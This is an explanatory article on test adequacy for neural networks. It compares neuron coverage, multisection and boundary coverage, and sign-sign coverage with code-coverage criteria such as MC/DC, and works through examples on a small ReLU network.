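# Neuron coverage as a measure of test adequacy for neural networks, and what pairwise and combinatorial coverage add

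## What it means to test a neural network enough

Neuron coverage measures how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a neural network. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple computing units called neurons. The weights that govern these units are set by training on data, not written by a programmer. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage as a counterpart to code coverage in ordinary software, and defined it as the share of neurons that at least one test input switches on. Other researchers soon proposed measures based on pairs of neurons, larger groups, or the on-off state of a whole layer. By April 2025 there were enough papers on the subject for *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) to survey 89 of them.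 All of these measures address an old problem in software engineering, which is how to decide when a program has been tested enough.

### Suites, criteria and oracles

Nobody can run a program on every possible input. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel allows 256^784 inputs, a number with 1,889 digits. The tester therefore picks a test suite, a finite set of inputs on which to run the program and check the result. An adequacy criterion is a rule for what the suite must exercise to count as sufficient. Each thing the suite must exercise is a coverage item, and coverage is the share of these items that the suite does exercise.

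*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) distinguishes two uses of a test adequacy criterion. The criterion can be a stopping rule, which gives a yes-or-no answer, or a measurement, which gives a score between 0 and 1. A team that sets a minimum score, say 0.9, turns the measurement into a stopping rule.

The rule that decides whether a test's output is correct is called the oracle, and most writers treat it separately from test adequacy. Zhu and colleagues note that the adequacy score does not depend on whether the outputs are correct, so a test suite can reach 100% on a program that gives only wrong answers. Pezzè and Young (2007) are stricter and count a criterion as satisfied only if every test also passes. Work on neural networks mostly follows the looser usage, in which coverage describes only the inputs.

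### Covering the code of a program

The simplest criterion is statement coverage, which counts the executable statements that the tests run. A two-line program from NASA's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) shows that full statement coverage can miss a simple error. The first line divides z by x if x > 1 and y = 0. The second adds 1 to z if z = 2 or y > 1. A single input, x = 2, y = 0, z = 4, runs both assignments and so gives full statement coverage. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, this input would still produce the same answer, 3, and the test would not reveal the mistake.

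Branch coverage counts transfers of control, so for every "if" the suite must include one case where the condition is true and one where it is false. Adding the input x = 1, y = 1, z = 0, which skips both assignments, completes the branch coverage of the little program. It does not expose the slip either, because "and" and "or" give the same result when both parts are true or both are false.

The mistake is inside the logical expression, so catching it requires a criterion that covers the parts of that expression. Testers call the whole expression a decision and its true-or-false parts conditions. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the suite to show that each condition affects the decision on its own. In its simplest form, it requires a pair of tests for each condition, in which that condition and the decision change while the other conditions stay the same. For the first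 line above, MC/DC requires a test in which x > 1 is true and y = 0 is false. One such test, with x = 2, y = 1, z = 4, exposes the mistake because the correct program returns 4 and the faulty one returns 3.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, whose work carries MC/DC over to networks, illustrate the criterion with the decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4). Four tests are enough:

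| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 together give every condition both values and the decision both outcomes. But all three conditions change between them, so it is unclear which one changed the decision. A program that mistakenly checked only "c ≠ 4" would pass both tests but fail test 3. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, tests 3 and 4 only in the second, and tests 1 and 4 only in the third, and the decision changes in each pair.

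Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) in general needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, whereas trying every combination takes 2^n. The difference matters in aviation, where Hayhurst and colleagues report flight software containing expressions with 36 or more conditions. With 36 conditions, MC/DC can take as few as 37 tests, while trying every combination takes about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Chilenski and Miller, who worked at Boeing and Rockwell's Collins avionics business, wrote about the criterion in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (1994). The aviation guidance document DO-178B requires statement coverage for software at levels A to C, coverage of both outcomes of each decision at levels A and B, and MC/DC only at level A, the most critical.

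### When one criterion is weaker than another

One coverage criterion is weaker than another if every test suite that achieves full coverage under the second also achieves it under the first. Sun and colleagues give an equivalent definition, in which any suite that falls short of 100% on the weaker criterion also falls short on the stronger. For example, statement coverage is weaker than branch coverage because a suite that takes every branch also executes every statement.

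Some pairs of criteria also can't be ranked by strength. Condition coverage requires each condition to take both values, and decision coverage requires the whole decision to take both. MC/DC is stronger than either, but neither of the two guarantees the other. For the decision (A or B), the tests (true, false) and (false, true) satisfy condition coverage but not decision coverage, because the decision is true both times. The tests (true, false) and (false, false) satisfy decision coverage but not condition coverage, because B is never true.

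This relation applies only to full coverage, so a suite's 80% on one criterion does not determine its score on another. It also does not imply that the stronger criterion finds more faults. Zhu and colleagues wrote that the exact relationship between a criterion and the correctness of the software that passes it remained unclear.

Some coverage items are infeasible, meaning that no input can exercise them, such as a statement that the program can never reach. A criterion with even one infeasible item never attains 100%, so every other criterion trivially counts as weaker than it. The usual remedy is to leave infeasible items out of the count, but this is only a partial solution because no general procedure can decide, for every program and every statement, whether some input reaches that statement.

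### Every input runs the same code

Statement coverage is a nearly useless measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested because, as *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains, the path through the code is mostly independent of the input values. A basic network runs as a sequence of matrix multiplications, each followed by an elementwise operation. The underlying library code may contain plenty of branches, but many of them depend on the size of the matrices, which the architecture fixes. The program will often run the same lines and take the same branches for two images that end up with different labels.

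Pei and colleagues measured the effect on fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets ranging from handwritten digits to malware. They drew ten random test inputs for each network and recorded which lines of the Python code ran. Line coverage was 100% for every network, and most needed only one input to reach it. Neuron coverage for the same ten inputs was at most 34%, and at most 1.5% on the three networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The neuron coverage percentages depend on how strongly a neuron must respond before it counts, but line coverage does not. The line coverage results show that code coverage cannot distinguish a poor test suite from a good one here, because what a network has learned lies in its weights, and every run of the program uses the same weights.

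### What counts as a failure

The test oracle is also harder to obtain. A tester of ordinary software can compare outputs with a specification. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Learning Testing* that people build learned systems to answer questions whose answers they don't already know. A human can usually label an image correctly, but Guo and colleagues stress that labelling is expensive and laborious at the scale testing requires.

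Pei and colleagues avoided the need for labels by running several networks trained for the same task and treating different outputs for the same input as a sign that at least one network was wrong. This method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share.

Sun and colleagues check the network's label for a new input against a finite set of correctly labelled inputs. The new input passes if it is close enough to one of these and the network gives both the same label. Ideally, a person would see no relevant difference between two inputs that count as close, but in practice testers choose a bound on some numerical distance, such as the largest change to any single pixel. The failures this oracle catches are adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly from correctly classified ones so that the network gives a different label.

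Adversarial examples have since served as the standard stand-in for faults in studies of this kind. They suit this role because a change too small for a person to notice cannot change the right label, so each one is a real mistake and no new labeling is needed. However, an adversarial example is what software engineers call a failure, which is a run that produces a wrong output, rather than a fault, which is a defect in the program. One fault can cause any number of failures, and Pei and colleagues warn that tiny changes to one misclassified image will yield many more with the same root cause. A suite with a thousand adversarial examples may therefore have uncovered a thousand weaknesses or only one.

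The stand-in also covers only mistakes that lie close to an input the network gets right, which leaves out mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars and mistakes a clown for a car because of the red nose. Slightly altering an ordinary face would not reveal that error. The number of adversarial examples also depends on the distance bound. A larger bound admits more of them, including some where a person might reasonably change the label too.

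### Neurons, signs and patterns

Since the code tells so little, the criteria for networks take their items from the values inside. A neuron in a hidden layer, that is, a layer between input and output, first forms a weighted sum of the values that arrive from the layer before and adds a constant called the bias. Write u for the result. The neuron then applies an activation function to u. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which gives

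v = u if u ≥ 0, and v = 0 otherwise.

A ReLU neuron passes its value on if the value is zero or positive, and outputs zero if the value is negative. Its activation sign is + in the first case and − in the second. The activation pattern for an input is the list of signs of all the neurons in a layer or in the whole network.

A programmer could write the ReLU as an "if" statement, and branch coverage would then require tests that take both branches. A single input typically does this, because every neuron uses the same line of code and some neurons take each branch. Branch coverage becomes informative only when the tester records it separately for each neuron.

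A small network from Sun and colleagues makes this concrete. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden layers of three neurons each, which can go by the names of first and second layer. All biases are zero. Two output neurons follow, but the examples do not involve them. The weights are

- first layer: [4, 0, −1; 1, −2, 1]
- second layer: [2, 3, −1; −7, 6, 4; 1, −5, 9]

Semicolons separate the rows. Each row holds the weights from one input or neuron, and each column holds the weights into one neuron of the next layer. The three neurons of the first layer therefore compute 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. For the input (0, 1), these values are 1, −2 and 1. The ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 1, so the first neuron of the second layer receives 2·1 − 7·0 + 1·1 = 3. The other two receive −2 and 8, calculated the same way. The table gives the values before the ReLU and the activation patterns for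 three inputs.

| Input | First layer | Pattern | Second layer | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, −2, 1 | + − + | 3, −2, 8 | + − + |
| (0, −1) | −1, 2, −1 | − + − | −14, 12, 8 | − + + |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, 0, −0.1 | + + − | 0.8, 1.2, −0.4 | + + − |

The patterns matter because they determine which formula the network applies. Once the signs in the first layer are fixed, each ReLU there either passes its value on unchanged or outputs zero, so the second layer receives linear functions of the network's inputs. The first neuron of the second layer receives 7x₁ + 3x₂ for every input with the first-layer pattern + − +, but 14x₂ for every input with the pattern − + −, even though its weights are the same.

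## Neuron coverage and why a full score says little

Neuron coverage takes only one fact about each neuron from these activation patterns, namely whether at least one test switched the neuron on. Pei and colleagues count a neuron as activated by an input if its output exceeds a threshold t. If N is the set of neurons in the network and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, the score of a test suite T is

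NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

where the vertical bars stand for the number of elements in a set. The formula printed in their paper requires the neuron to exceed the threshold on all inputs. This seems to be a slip, because their experiments count a neuron as covered once a single input activates it. In their own illustration, a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons and so scores 5/8, or 0.625. Further pictures can only raise the score, since a covered neuron stays covered.

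With t = 0, a ReLU neuron is activated when its activation sign is +, unless its value is exactly zero. For example, on the input (0.1, 0), the second neuron of the first layer has the value zero, so its sign is + but its output does not exceed 0. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) defines neuron coverage by the sign and would count this neuron.

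### The threshold and the scaling

Pei and colleagues set the threshold at 0 when they searched for errors and at 0.75 when they compared neuron coverage with code coverage. A fixed threshold is awkward if one layer produces values around 0.5 and another produces values around 50. For networks with this problem they first rescale the outputs of each layer to lie between 0 and 1:

scaled output = (output − smallest output in the layer) / (largest output in the layer − smallest output in the layer).

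Scaling uses the smallest and largest outputs in the layer for the given input, so a neuron's scaled value depends on how it compares with the other neurons there. The second layer of the small network is an example.

| Input | Outputs after the ReLU | Scaled outputs | Neuron above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 3, 0, 8 | 0.375, 0, 1 | third |
| (0, −1) | 0, 12, 8 | 0, 1, 0.67 | second |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 1.6, 1.1, 1.1 | 1, 0, 0 | first |

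The first neuron outputs 3 on the input (0, 1) but does not count as activated, because the third neuron outputs 8. It does count on (0.1, 0.3), where it outputs only 1.6, because that is the highest output in its layer. The other two neurons output 1.1 on that input, but their scaled value is 0, the same as for a neuron that is switched off. Multiplying an input by ten would not change the scaled values here, because all biases are zero.

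The first two inputs in the table therefore cover all six of the network's neurons at a threshold of 0 without scaling, but only five at a threshold of 0.75 with scaling. A neuron coverage figure means little unless the threshold and scaling are stated with it.

### The case for neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is based on the idea that each neuron tends to detect its own feature, such as an edge or a wheel. Pei and colleagues take this idea from earlier work on what individual neurons respond to. If it is right, the number of activated neurons is a rough count of the rules that a test suite has exercised.

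They tested the idea on LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset, using 100 pairs of images that showed the same digit and 100 pairs that showed different digits. Each image activated about 84 of the network's 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit had 74.2 activated neurons in common on average, compared with 45.9 for images of different digits, so a varied suite tends to reach more neurons than a uniform one. But 45.9 is still well above the roughly 26 that two random sets of 84 neurons would share, so even images of different digits activate many of the same neurons.

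Neuron coverage can also tell apart test suites that code coverage cannot, since ten images are already enough to run every line of code. At a threshold of 0.75, all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered 57.7% of the neurons in LeNet-1, 76.4% in LeNet-4 and 83.6% in LeNet-5, while ten random images covered a third or less. For the networks that detect malicious PDF files, the full test set covered 100% of the neurons.

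Pei and colleagues also used neuron coverage to generate new tests. Their tool, DeepXplore, starts from an input to which several networks give the same label c, and changes it step by step to increase the quantity

(sum of F_k(x)[c] over all networks k except j) − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x).

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to label c, and j is one network picked at random. Raising the first term and lowering F_j(x)[c] pushes network j to disagree with the rest. The last term, f_n(x), is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet, so raising it brings that neuron closer to being covered. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance these aims. Every term has a gradient with respect to the input, so the tool can calculate which small change to the pixels increases the sum fastest. The tester can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as making the whole picture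 brighter or darker.

The search produced between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which the networks disagreed, from 2,000 starting inputs for each network. One error it found was in a driving network, which correctly steered left on a photograph of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

Pei and colleagues then compared three suites, each 1% the size of the original test set. The inputs from DeepXplore covered on average 34.4% more neurons than randomly picked inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. Because DeepXplore is designed to activate uncovered neurons, its higher score proves that the search works but not that the extra neurons matter.

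A second experiment comes closer to answering that question. Pei and colleagues ran the search on MNIST three times with the coverage term and three times without it, and measured how far the generated images had moved from their starting images. They call this distance diversity, although it doesn't compare the generated images with one another.

| Run | Average distance without the term | Average distance with the term | Coverage without | Coverage with |
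|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 | 283.3 | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 194.6 | 253.2 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 170.8 | 182.7 | 68.9% | 70.2% |

Pei and colleagues conclude that even a small gain in neuron coverage can make the tests much more diverse. But in the second run the average distance rose by 30% while coverage rose by 1.1 percentage points, so a tester who looked only at the coverage scores would hardly notice a difference between the suites. The searches with the coverage term also found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. They accept this in exchange for more varied tests, since many disagreements can share one cause.

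### Full coverage from two inputs

According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), a high coverage score is usually taken to mean that the tests have reached more of the network's behaviour and that undetected bugs are therefore less likely. But even a full score guarantees little. In the small network, two tests are enough for 100% neuron coverage, because at a threshold of 0 the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) together cover all six neurons.

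A neuron can count as covered without ever having been off. The third neuron of the second layer outputs 8 on both inputs, so the next layer has never been tested without its contribution. The input (0.1, 0) would switch the neuron off, since its value there is −0.4, but a tester who stops at full coverage has no reason to add that input. Statement coverage has the same weakness in ordinary code, where a test suite can run every statement without ever skipping the body of an "if".

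A tester can easily close this gap by requiring every neuron to be on in at least one test and off in at least one other, much as branch coverage requires both outcomes of every "if". This only doubles the number of coverage items.

### The same record for different behaviour

A more serious gap is that a test suite can turn every neuron both on and off and still miss combinations of activations. For two neurons in the same layer, with + for on and − for off, one suite might produce (+, +) and (−, −), while another produces (+, −) and (−, +). Each neuron is on once and off once in both suites, so a score computed one neuron at a time is the same for both. If the network has a fault that appears only when both neurons are on, only the first suite reveals it.

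This case occurs in the small network. Suite A is the earlier suite, and suite B consists of the inputs (−1, 1) and (0.1, −0.1).

| Suite | Input | First-layer pattern | Second-layer pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | + − + | + − + |
| A | (0, −1) | − + − | − + + |
| B | (−1, 1) | − − + | + − + |
| B | (0.1, −0.1) | + + − | − + + |

In both suite A and suite B, the same five of the six neurons are on once and off once. The sixth, the last neuron of the second layer, is on in all four tests. The two suites also produce the same two patterns in the second layer. But the first two neurons of the first layer are never on together in suite A, whereas the input (0.1, −0.1) in suite B switches on both.

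The difference matters because a neuron in the next layer sums contributions from the whole previous layer. When the first two neurons of the first layer are on and the third is off, the first neuron of the second layer receives 2(4x₁ + x₂) − 7(−2x₂), or 8x₁ + 16x₂. This differs from the two formulas that apply to the tests in suite A, 7x₁ + 3x₂ and 14x₂.

The new formula gives 0.64 for the input (0.1, −0.01) and −0.8 for (0.1, −0.1). The neuron switches from on to off between them, where x₂ = −x₁/2. The first neuron of the first layer raises its value and the second lowers it, so whether it is on depends on which effect is stronger. Suite A tests each effect only without the other, so it doesn't test how the network balances the two. If training had left the weight −7 slightly too large or too small, the on-off boundary would be in the wrong place, and suite A would have no tests in the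 region around it.

Full neuron coverage can miss a fault that appears only when two neurons respond strongly together. In an illustration by Pei and colleagues, one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, and the network mistakes a clown for a car when both respond strongly. An ordinary face activates the first neuron and a red car activates the second, so these two pictures cover both neurons. The network labels both pictures correctly, so the tests don't reveal the mistake. Pei and colleagues write that random inputs are unlikely to produce such a combination of high outputs. Their search might find one, but neuron coverage does not require it.

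Even if each neuron detects a separate feature, a network has to combine those features to choose a label, and it can combine them wrongly. Tests of joint behaviour can therefore reveal faults that tests of each neuron separately miss, even if neurons mostly work independently, as Pei and colleagues suggest. Sekhon and Fleming (2019) argue in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* that combinations of values within a layer affect the next layer, so they propose a criterion based on triplets of neurons. Pei and colleagues also concede that a single neuron does not always correspond to a particular object or property.

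The argument concerns only what a full score guarantees, so how often faults of this kind occur in real networks remains an open question. Test suites with higher neuron coverage may still tend to find more faults in practice, but only studies of the correlation can establish whether they do.

### How quickly the score fills up

Simple arithmetic suggests that high neuron coverage is often easy to reach, so requiring it won't necessarily make up for these gaps by making testers try many different inputs. If a neuron is on for a share p of all inputs, the chance that m independent random tests all miss it is (1 − p)^m. For a neuron that is on 30% of the time, this is about 3% after ten tests and about 1 in 7,500 after 25. Only neurons that rarely switch on are likely to remain uncovered after many tests.

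Experiments from 2017 to 2019, all on small networks for MNIST, gave very different figures.

| Source | Networks | Test inputs | Threshold | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | three LeNets | 10 random images | 0.75 | 25.7% to 33.1% |
| Pei and colleagues | three LeNets | all 10,000 test images | 0.75 | 57.7% to 83.6% |
| Sun and colleagues (2018) | ten fully connected networks | 25 altered images | 0 | almost 100% |
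| Sun and colleagues (2019) | ten fully connected networks | all test images of the digit 0 | 0 | over 90% |
| Sekhon and Fleming | LeNet-1 | 2 generated images | 0 | 100% |
| Sekhon and Fleming | three LeNets | 10 random images | 0, as stated | 30.5% on average |
| Sekhon and Fleming | three LeNets | 550 generated images | 0 | 98.5% on average |

Coverage scores vary partly because experiments use different thresholds. A neuron with an output slightly above zero counts as covered at a threshold of 0 but not at 0.75. This alone could explain why 25 images reached nearly full coverage in one experiment while 10,000 images fell far short of it in another.

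The networks also differ. Pei and colleagues count only 52 neurons in LeNet-1, and Sekhon and Fleming report that most test images activate all of them, so two images can easily reach full coverage. Sun and colleagues tested networks with three to five hidden layers of 20 to 100 neurons each, in which every neuron received input from the whole previous layer.

The choice of inputs also affects the score. Sun and colleagues picked the 25 images at random from the MNIST test set, then replaced every pixel of value 0 with a random value of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, to raise the coverage. Most of an MNIST image is black background, so this changed a large part of each picture. Later writers, including Sekhon and Fleming, are therefore only partly right to describe the images as random. The experiment shows that a tester who wants a high score can get one with little effort, but not that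 25 unaltered images would do as well. None of the 25 was an adversarial example, although other tests by the same group found adversarial examples in all ten networks in the published paper.

The figure of 30.5% for ten random images is doubtful. Sekhon and Fleming give the threshold as 0, but 30.5% is exactly the average of the three scores that Pei and colleagues had reported for ten random images on the same networks at a threshold of 0.75. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Sekhon and Fleming's remark that most images activate all of LeNet-1's neurons. Ten random images should then cover nearly all of that network's neurons, and the average over three networks could hardly be below 33%. The stated threshold may therefore be wrong for this figure. If so, the rise from 30.5% to 98.5% is due to a change of threshold as well as the larger number of tests.

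The result for the digit 0 is the most telling because it involves no altered or generated images. Sun and colleagues started with the test images of a single digit and added the other digits one at a time. They reasoned that images of one digit exercise roughly a tenth of what the network is for, so a good measure should start low and rise as digits are added. But with only images of 0, neuron coverage was already above 90% on all ten networks. A tester who required at least 90% coverage would have stopped there, without testing the other nine digits.

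Neuron coverage also reaches 100% well before tests stop finding errors. Sekhon and Fleming found that the first two images generated for LeNet-1 brought coverage to 100%, but later images kept revealing new disagreements between networks long after that.

A higher threshold makes the score rise more slowly, but it also makes an incomplete score harder to interpret. At 0.75, the 10,000 test images activated 30 of the 52 neurons in LeNet-1. The other 22 may need unusual images that the test set lacks, or they may be infeasible items that no image can activate, and the score is the same in either case. A higher threshold also doesn't make the score measure joint behaviour. The example of the two suites still holds if "+" means "above 0.75".

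### Finer measures of single neurons

Another possible remedy is to record more about each neuron than whether it was on. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues proposed several criteria of this sort in *DeepGauge* (2018). They first run the network on its training data and note the lowest and highest output of each neuron, low(n) and high(n). Three of their criteria use this range:

- **k-multisection coverage** divides the range from low(n) to high(n) into k equal sections. Each section of each neuron is a coverage item, and a test exercises it if the neuron's output falls inside. A network with |N| neurons has k · |N| items.
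- **Boundary coverage** has two items for each neuron, an output above high(n) and an output below low(n), which makes 2 · |N| items.
- **Strong activation coverage** keeps only the upper of these two items and so has |N| items.

These criteria can expose faults that neuron coverage misses because it records only whether each neuron turned on. For example, a fault might appear only when a neuron's output is moderate, or only when it is larger than any the neuron produced in training. Full k-multisection coverage also implies full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, provided that k is at least 2 and every neuron was on for some training input, because the tests must then reach the top section of each neuron's range.

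A full score on this measure does not quite guarantee that every neuron has been off. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 when it is off, so the lowest section of its range usually starts at 0. If k = 2 and the neuron's highest output is 8, this section runs from 0 to 4, and an output of 3 covers it even though the neuron is on. The comparison Sun and colleagues make between the case k = 2 and branch coverage is therefore only approximate. In their experiment with the digit 0, this measure also started above 90% on all ten networks.

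If a ReLU neuron was off for at least one training input, then low(n) is 0. Its output can't go below 0, so the lower-boundary item for that neuron is infeasible. If this holds for every neuron, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%, however many tests the suite contains.

Outputs above the upper boundary are possible but may require strange inputs. Sun and colleagues generated tests that had to push neurons in VGG-16, a large network trained on ImageNet, past their highest training outputs, and 22.7% of these tests were adversarial examples. But the average distance from the original image, measured by the largest change to any pixel, was 3.49. This was much greater than for the adversarial examples they found with sign-sign coverage, a criterion for neurons in adjacent layers. At such a distance the original label may no longer apply, so a different label need not be a mistake.

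All three criteria still measure each neuron separately, so they have the same limitation as neuron coverage. If a tester could set every neuron's output at will, the first test could put every neuron in its lowest section, the next could put every neuron in its second section, and so on, until k tests had exercised every section of every neuron. Fewer than k tests can't be enough, because each test puts a neuron in only one section. With k = 1,000, LeNet-5 has 268,000 coverage items, but in principle 1,000 tests could exercise them all. Boundary coverage would take two tests, one with every output above its range and one with every output below, and strong activation coverage would take only the first of these.

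In such a suite, all the neurons rise and fall together. Another suite could take one neuron through its sections from lowest to highest while taking a second neuron from highest to lowest. Both suites exercise every section of both neurons, so they have the same k-multisection coverage. For k = 2, these are the earlier suites with "low" and "high" in place of "off" and "on".

Dividing each neuron's range into more sections reduces the share of joint behaviour that a full score guarantees. Two neurons with k sections each have k² combinations of sections, but k tests can produce at most k of them, or 1/k of the total. That is half for k = 2, a tenth for k = 10 and a thousandth for k = 1,000.

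The outputs of real neurons can't vary this freely, because their weights and shared inputs tie them together. A tester will usually need far more than k tests to exercise every section, and some of the extra tests will produce new combinations by accident, depending on the network and the available images. To make sure that a particular combination occurs, the tester needs a criterion whose coverage items involve more than one neuron.

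## Sign-sign coverage of neurons in adjacent layers

Each coverage item in sign-sign (SS) coverage involves neurons from two adjacent layers. Sun and colleagues modelled it on MC/DC, the aviation criterion in which two tests show that one condition can by itself change the outcome of a logical expression. They treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons that feed into it as its conditions, because a neuron combines values from the previous layer into one result that is either on or off. Neurons in later layers are thought to represent more complex features than those in earlier layers. If so, a tester should check how the simple features affect the complex ones, as well as whether each feature appears.

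### The definition

A coverage item is a pair of neurons, with a condition neuron c in one hidden layer and a decision neuron d in the next. Two tests x and y cover the pair (c, d) if

1. c has different activation signs on x and y,
2. every other neuron in the same layer as c has the same sign on x as on y, and
3. d has different signs on x and y.

If P is the set of all such neuron pairs, the score of a test suite T is

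SS(T) = |{(c, d) in P : some x and y in T cover (c, d)}| / |P|.

The definition does not restrict the other neurons in d's layer or any neurons outside the layers of c and d. The two tests do not have to look alike or have the same label. If c is the only neuron in its layer that changes sign, the two tests cover one neuron pair for each neuron in the next layer that also changes sign.

The original definition also allows pairs that include neurons in the input or output layer, but those neurons have no activation function and so no activation sign. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) restricts the criterion to pairs of hidden neurons, as do the examples below.

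### Two pairs out of nine

The small network has three neurons in each hidden layer and therefore nine neuron pairs. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the neurons of the first layer, and d₁, d₂ and d₃ those of the second. Sun and colleagues illustrate SS coverage with the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1), which give these values before the ReLU:

| Input | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
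| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |
| Sign | changes | same | same | changes | same | changes |

In the first layer, only c₁ changes sign, because zero counts as + and c₂ is therefore + in both tests. In the second layer, d₁ and d₃ change sign. The two tests cover (c₁, d₁) and (c₁, d₃), so their score is 2/9, or 22%.

Suite A from the previous section, which consists of (0, 1) and (0, −1), has full neuron coverage but zero SS coverage. The first-layer patterns are + − + and − + −, so all three neurons change sign together and no pair meets the second requirement. All nine pairs are feasible in this network, so the zero coverage is due to the choice of tests.

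Suite A also had no test in which c₁ and c₂ were on together, which a suite that covers (c₁, d₁) must have. The value of d₁ is 2 times the output of c₁, minus 7 times the output of c₂, plus the output of c₃, so it can be negative only if c₂ is on. Since c₂ has to keep its sign, it is on in both tests, and c₁ is on in one of them. But the input (0.1, 0) satisfies this requirement with c₂ at exactly zero, and a test with c₂ at zero cannot reveal a mistake in the weight −7.

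### Full SS coverage implies full neuron coverage

SS coverage is stronger than neuron coverage, provided a neuron counts as activated when its sign is +. Suppose a test suite covers every pair of hidden neurons in adjacent layers, and let n be any hidden neuron.

- If n is not in the first hidden layer, it is the decision neuron of some pair. Two tests in the suite cover that pair, so n has different signs on them and is + on one.
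- If n is in the first hidden layer, it is the condition neuron of some pair, as long as the network has a second hidden layer. The two tests that cover this pair again give n different signs.

Every neuron is therefore on in at least one test. Sun and colleagues prove this using only the first argument, which would need signs in the input layer to cover the first hidden layer. The second argument covers that layer.

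The proof also shows that every neuron is off in at least one test, which neuron coverage does not require. A single covered pair shows that both of its neurons have been on and off, so a suite can activate every neuron while falling well short of full SS coverage. The result does not extend to a higher threshold such as 0.75, because a neuron can change sign without ever producing a large output. Suite A shows that full neuron coverage does not imply full SS coverage.

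### Three variants

Two tests can isolate a condition neuron without changing the sign of any decision neuron. Suites A and B together contain two such pairs, (0, 1) with (−1, 1) and (0, −1) with (0.1, −0.1). In each pair, c₁ is the only first-layer neuron that changes sign, and the second-layer signs stay the same, so even the combined suite of four tests has zero SS coverage. Yet the value of d₂ falls from 12 to 2.1 in the second pair.

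Sun and colleagues define three variants to catch such changes. The tester chooses a rule for how large a change in value must be to count.

- **Sign-value coverage** requires c to change sign alone in its layer, while d keeps its sign but changes its value by enough to satisfy the rule. If a ratio of 5 is enough, the fall of d₂ from 12 to 2.1 covers (c₁, d₂).
- **Value-sign coverage** requires d to change sign although no neuron in the earlier layer does, and the value of c must change by enough. The inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1) both have the first-layer pattern + − +, but d₃ goes from 8 to −0.5.
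- **Value-value coverage** requires large enough changes in the values of both c and d, while d and the whole layer of c keep their signs. Between (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5), for example, d₃ falls from 8 to 2.7.

A suitable rule for what counts as "enough" can turn older criteria into special cases. For example, if d must exceed its highest output in training, sign-value coverage includes the upper half of boundary coverage. Sun and colleagues concede that they chose these four criteria empirically and that there are other ways to identify cause and effect in a network.

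In their experiments, the value of d had to at least double for sign-value coverage and grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage. They set no rule for c, so value-sign and value-value coverage hardly depend on which condition neuron a pair contains, and two tests that cover one pair will normally cover every other pair with the same decision neuron. A high score on these two variants is therefore easier to reach than one would expect from the number of pairs.

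### Is the effect independent?

Sun and colleagues' own example does not support their claim that SS coverage provides evidence that the condition neuron's sign change independently affects the decision neuron's sign. The table splits the value of d₁ into the contributions from each first-layer neuron. The last two rows are calculated by changing only one neuron's output and keeping the others as they were for (0.1, 0).

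| Case | From c₁ | From c₂ | From c₃ | d₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0.1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Input (0, −1) | 0 | −14 | 0 | −14 |
| Only c₁ changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only c₂ changes | 0.8 | −14 | 0 | −13.2 |

Switching off c₁ alone would leave d₁ at 0, which still counts as +. The sign of d₁ changes because the output of c₂ rises from 0 to 2, which would have been enough on its own. But under SS coverage the change counts as an effect of c₁, because the sign of c₂ was + both times.

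The other covered pair, (c₁, d₃), passes this check only because 0 counts as positive. Switching off c₁ alone would move d₃ from −0.4 to 0, changing its sign from − to +. But the ReLU outputs 0 for both values, and the next layer would receive the same input.

This cannot happen in MC/DC, where each condition is either true or false. If only one condition changes between two tests, only that condition can have changed the decision. In a network, a neuron that stays − outputs 0 in both tests, so it cannot contribute to the difference. But the sign + includes every value from zero upwards, so a neuron that stays + can send very different values to the next layer. When a decision neuron has many active inputs, the change in its value is the sum of many such differences, and SS coverage restricts only the neurons' signs.

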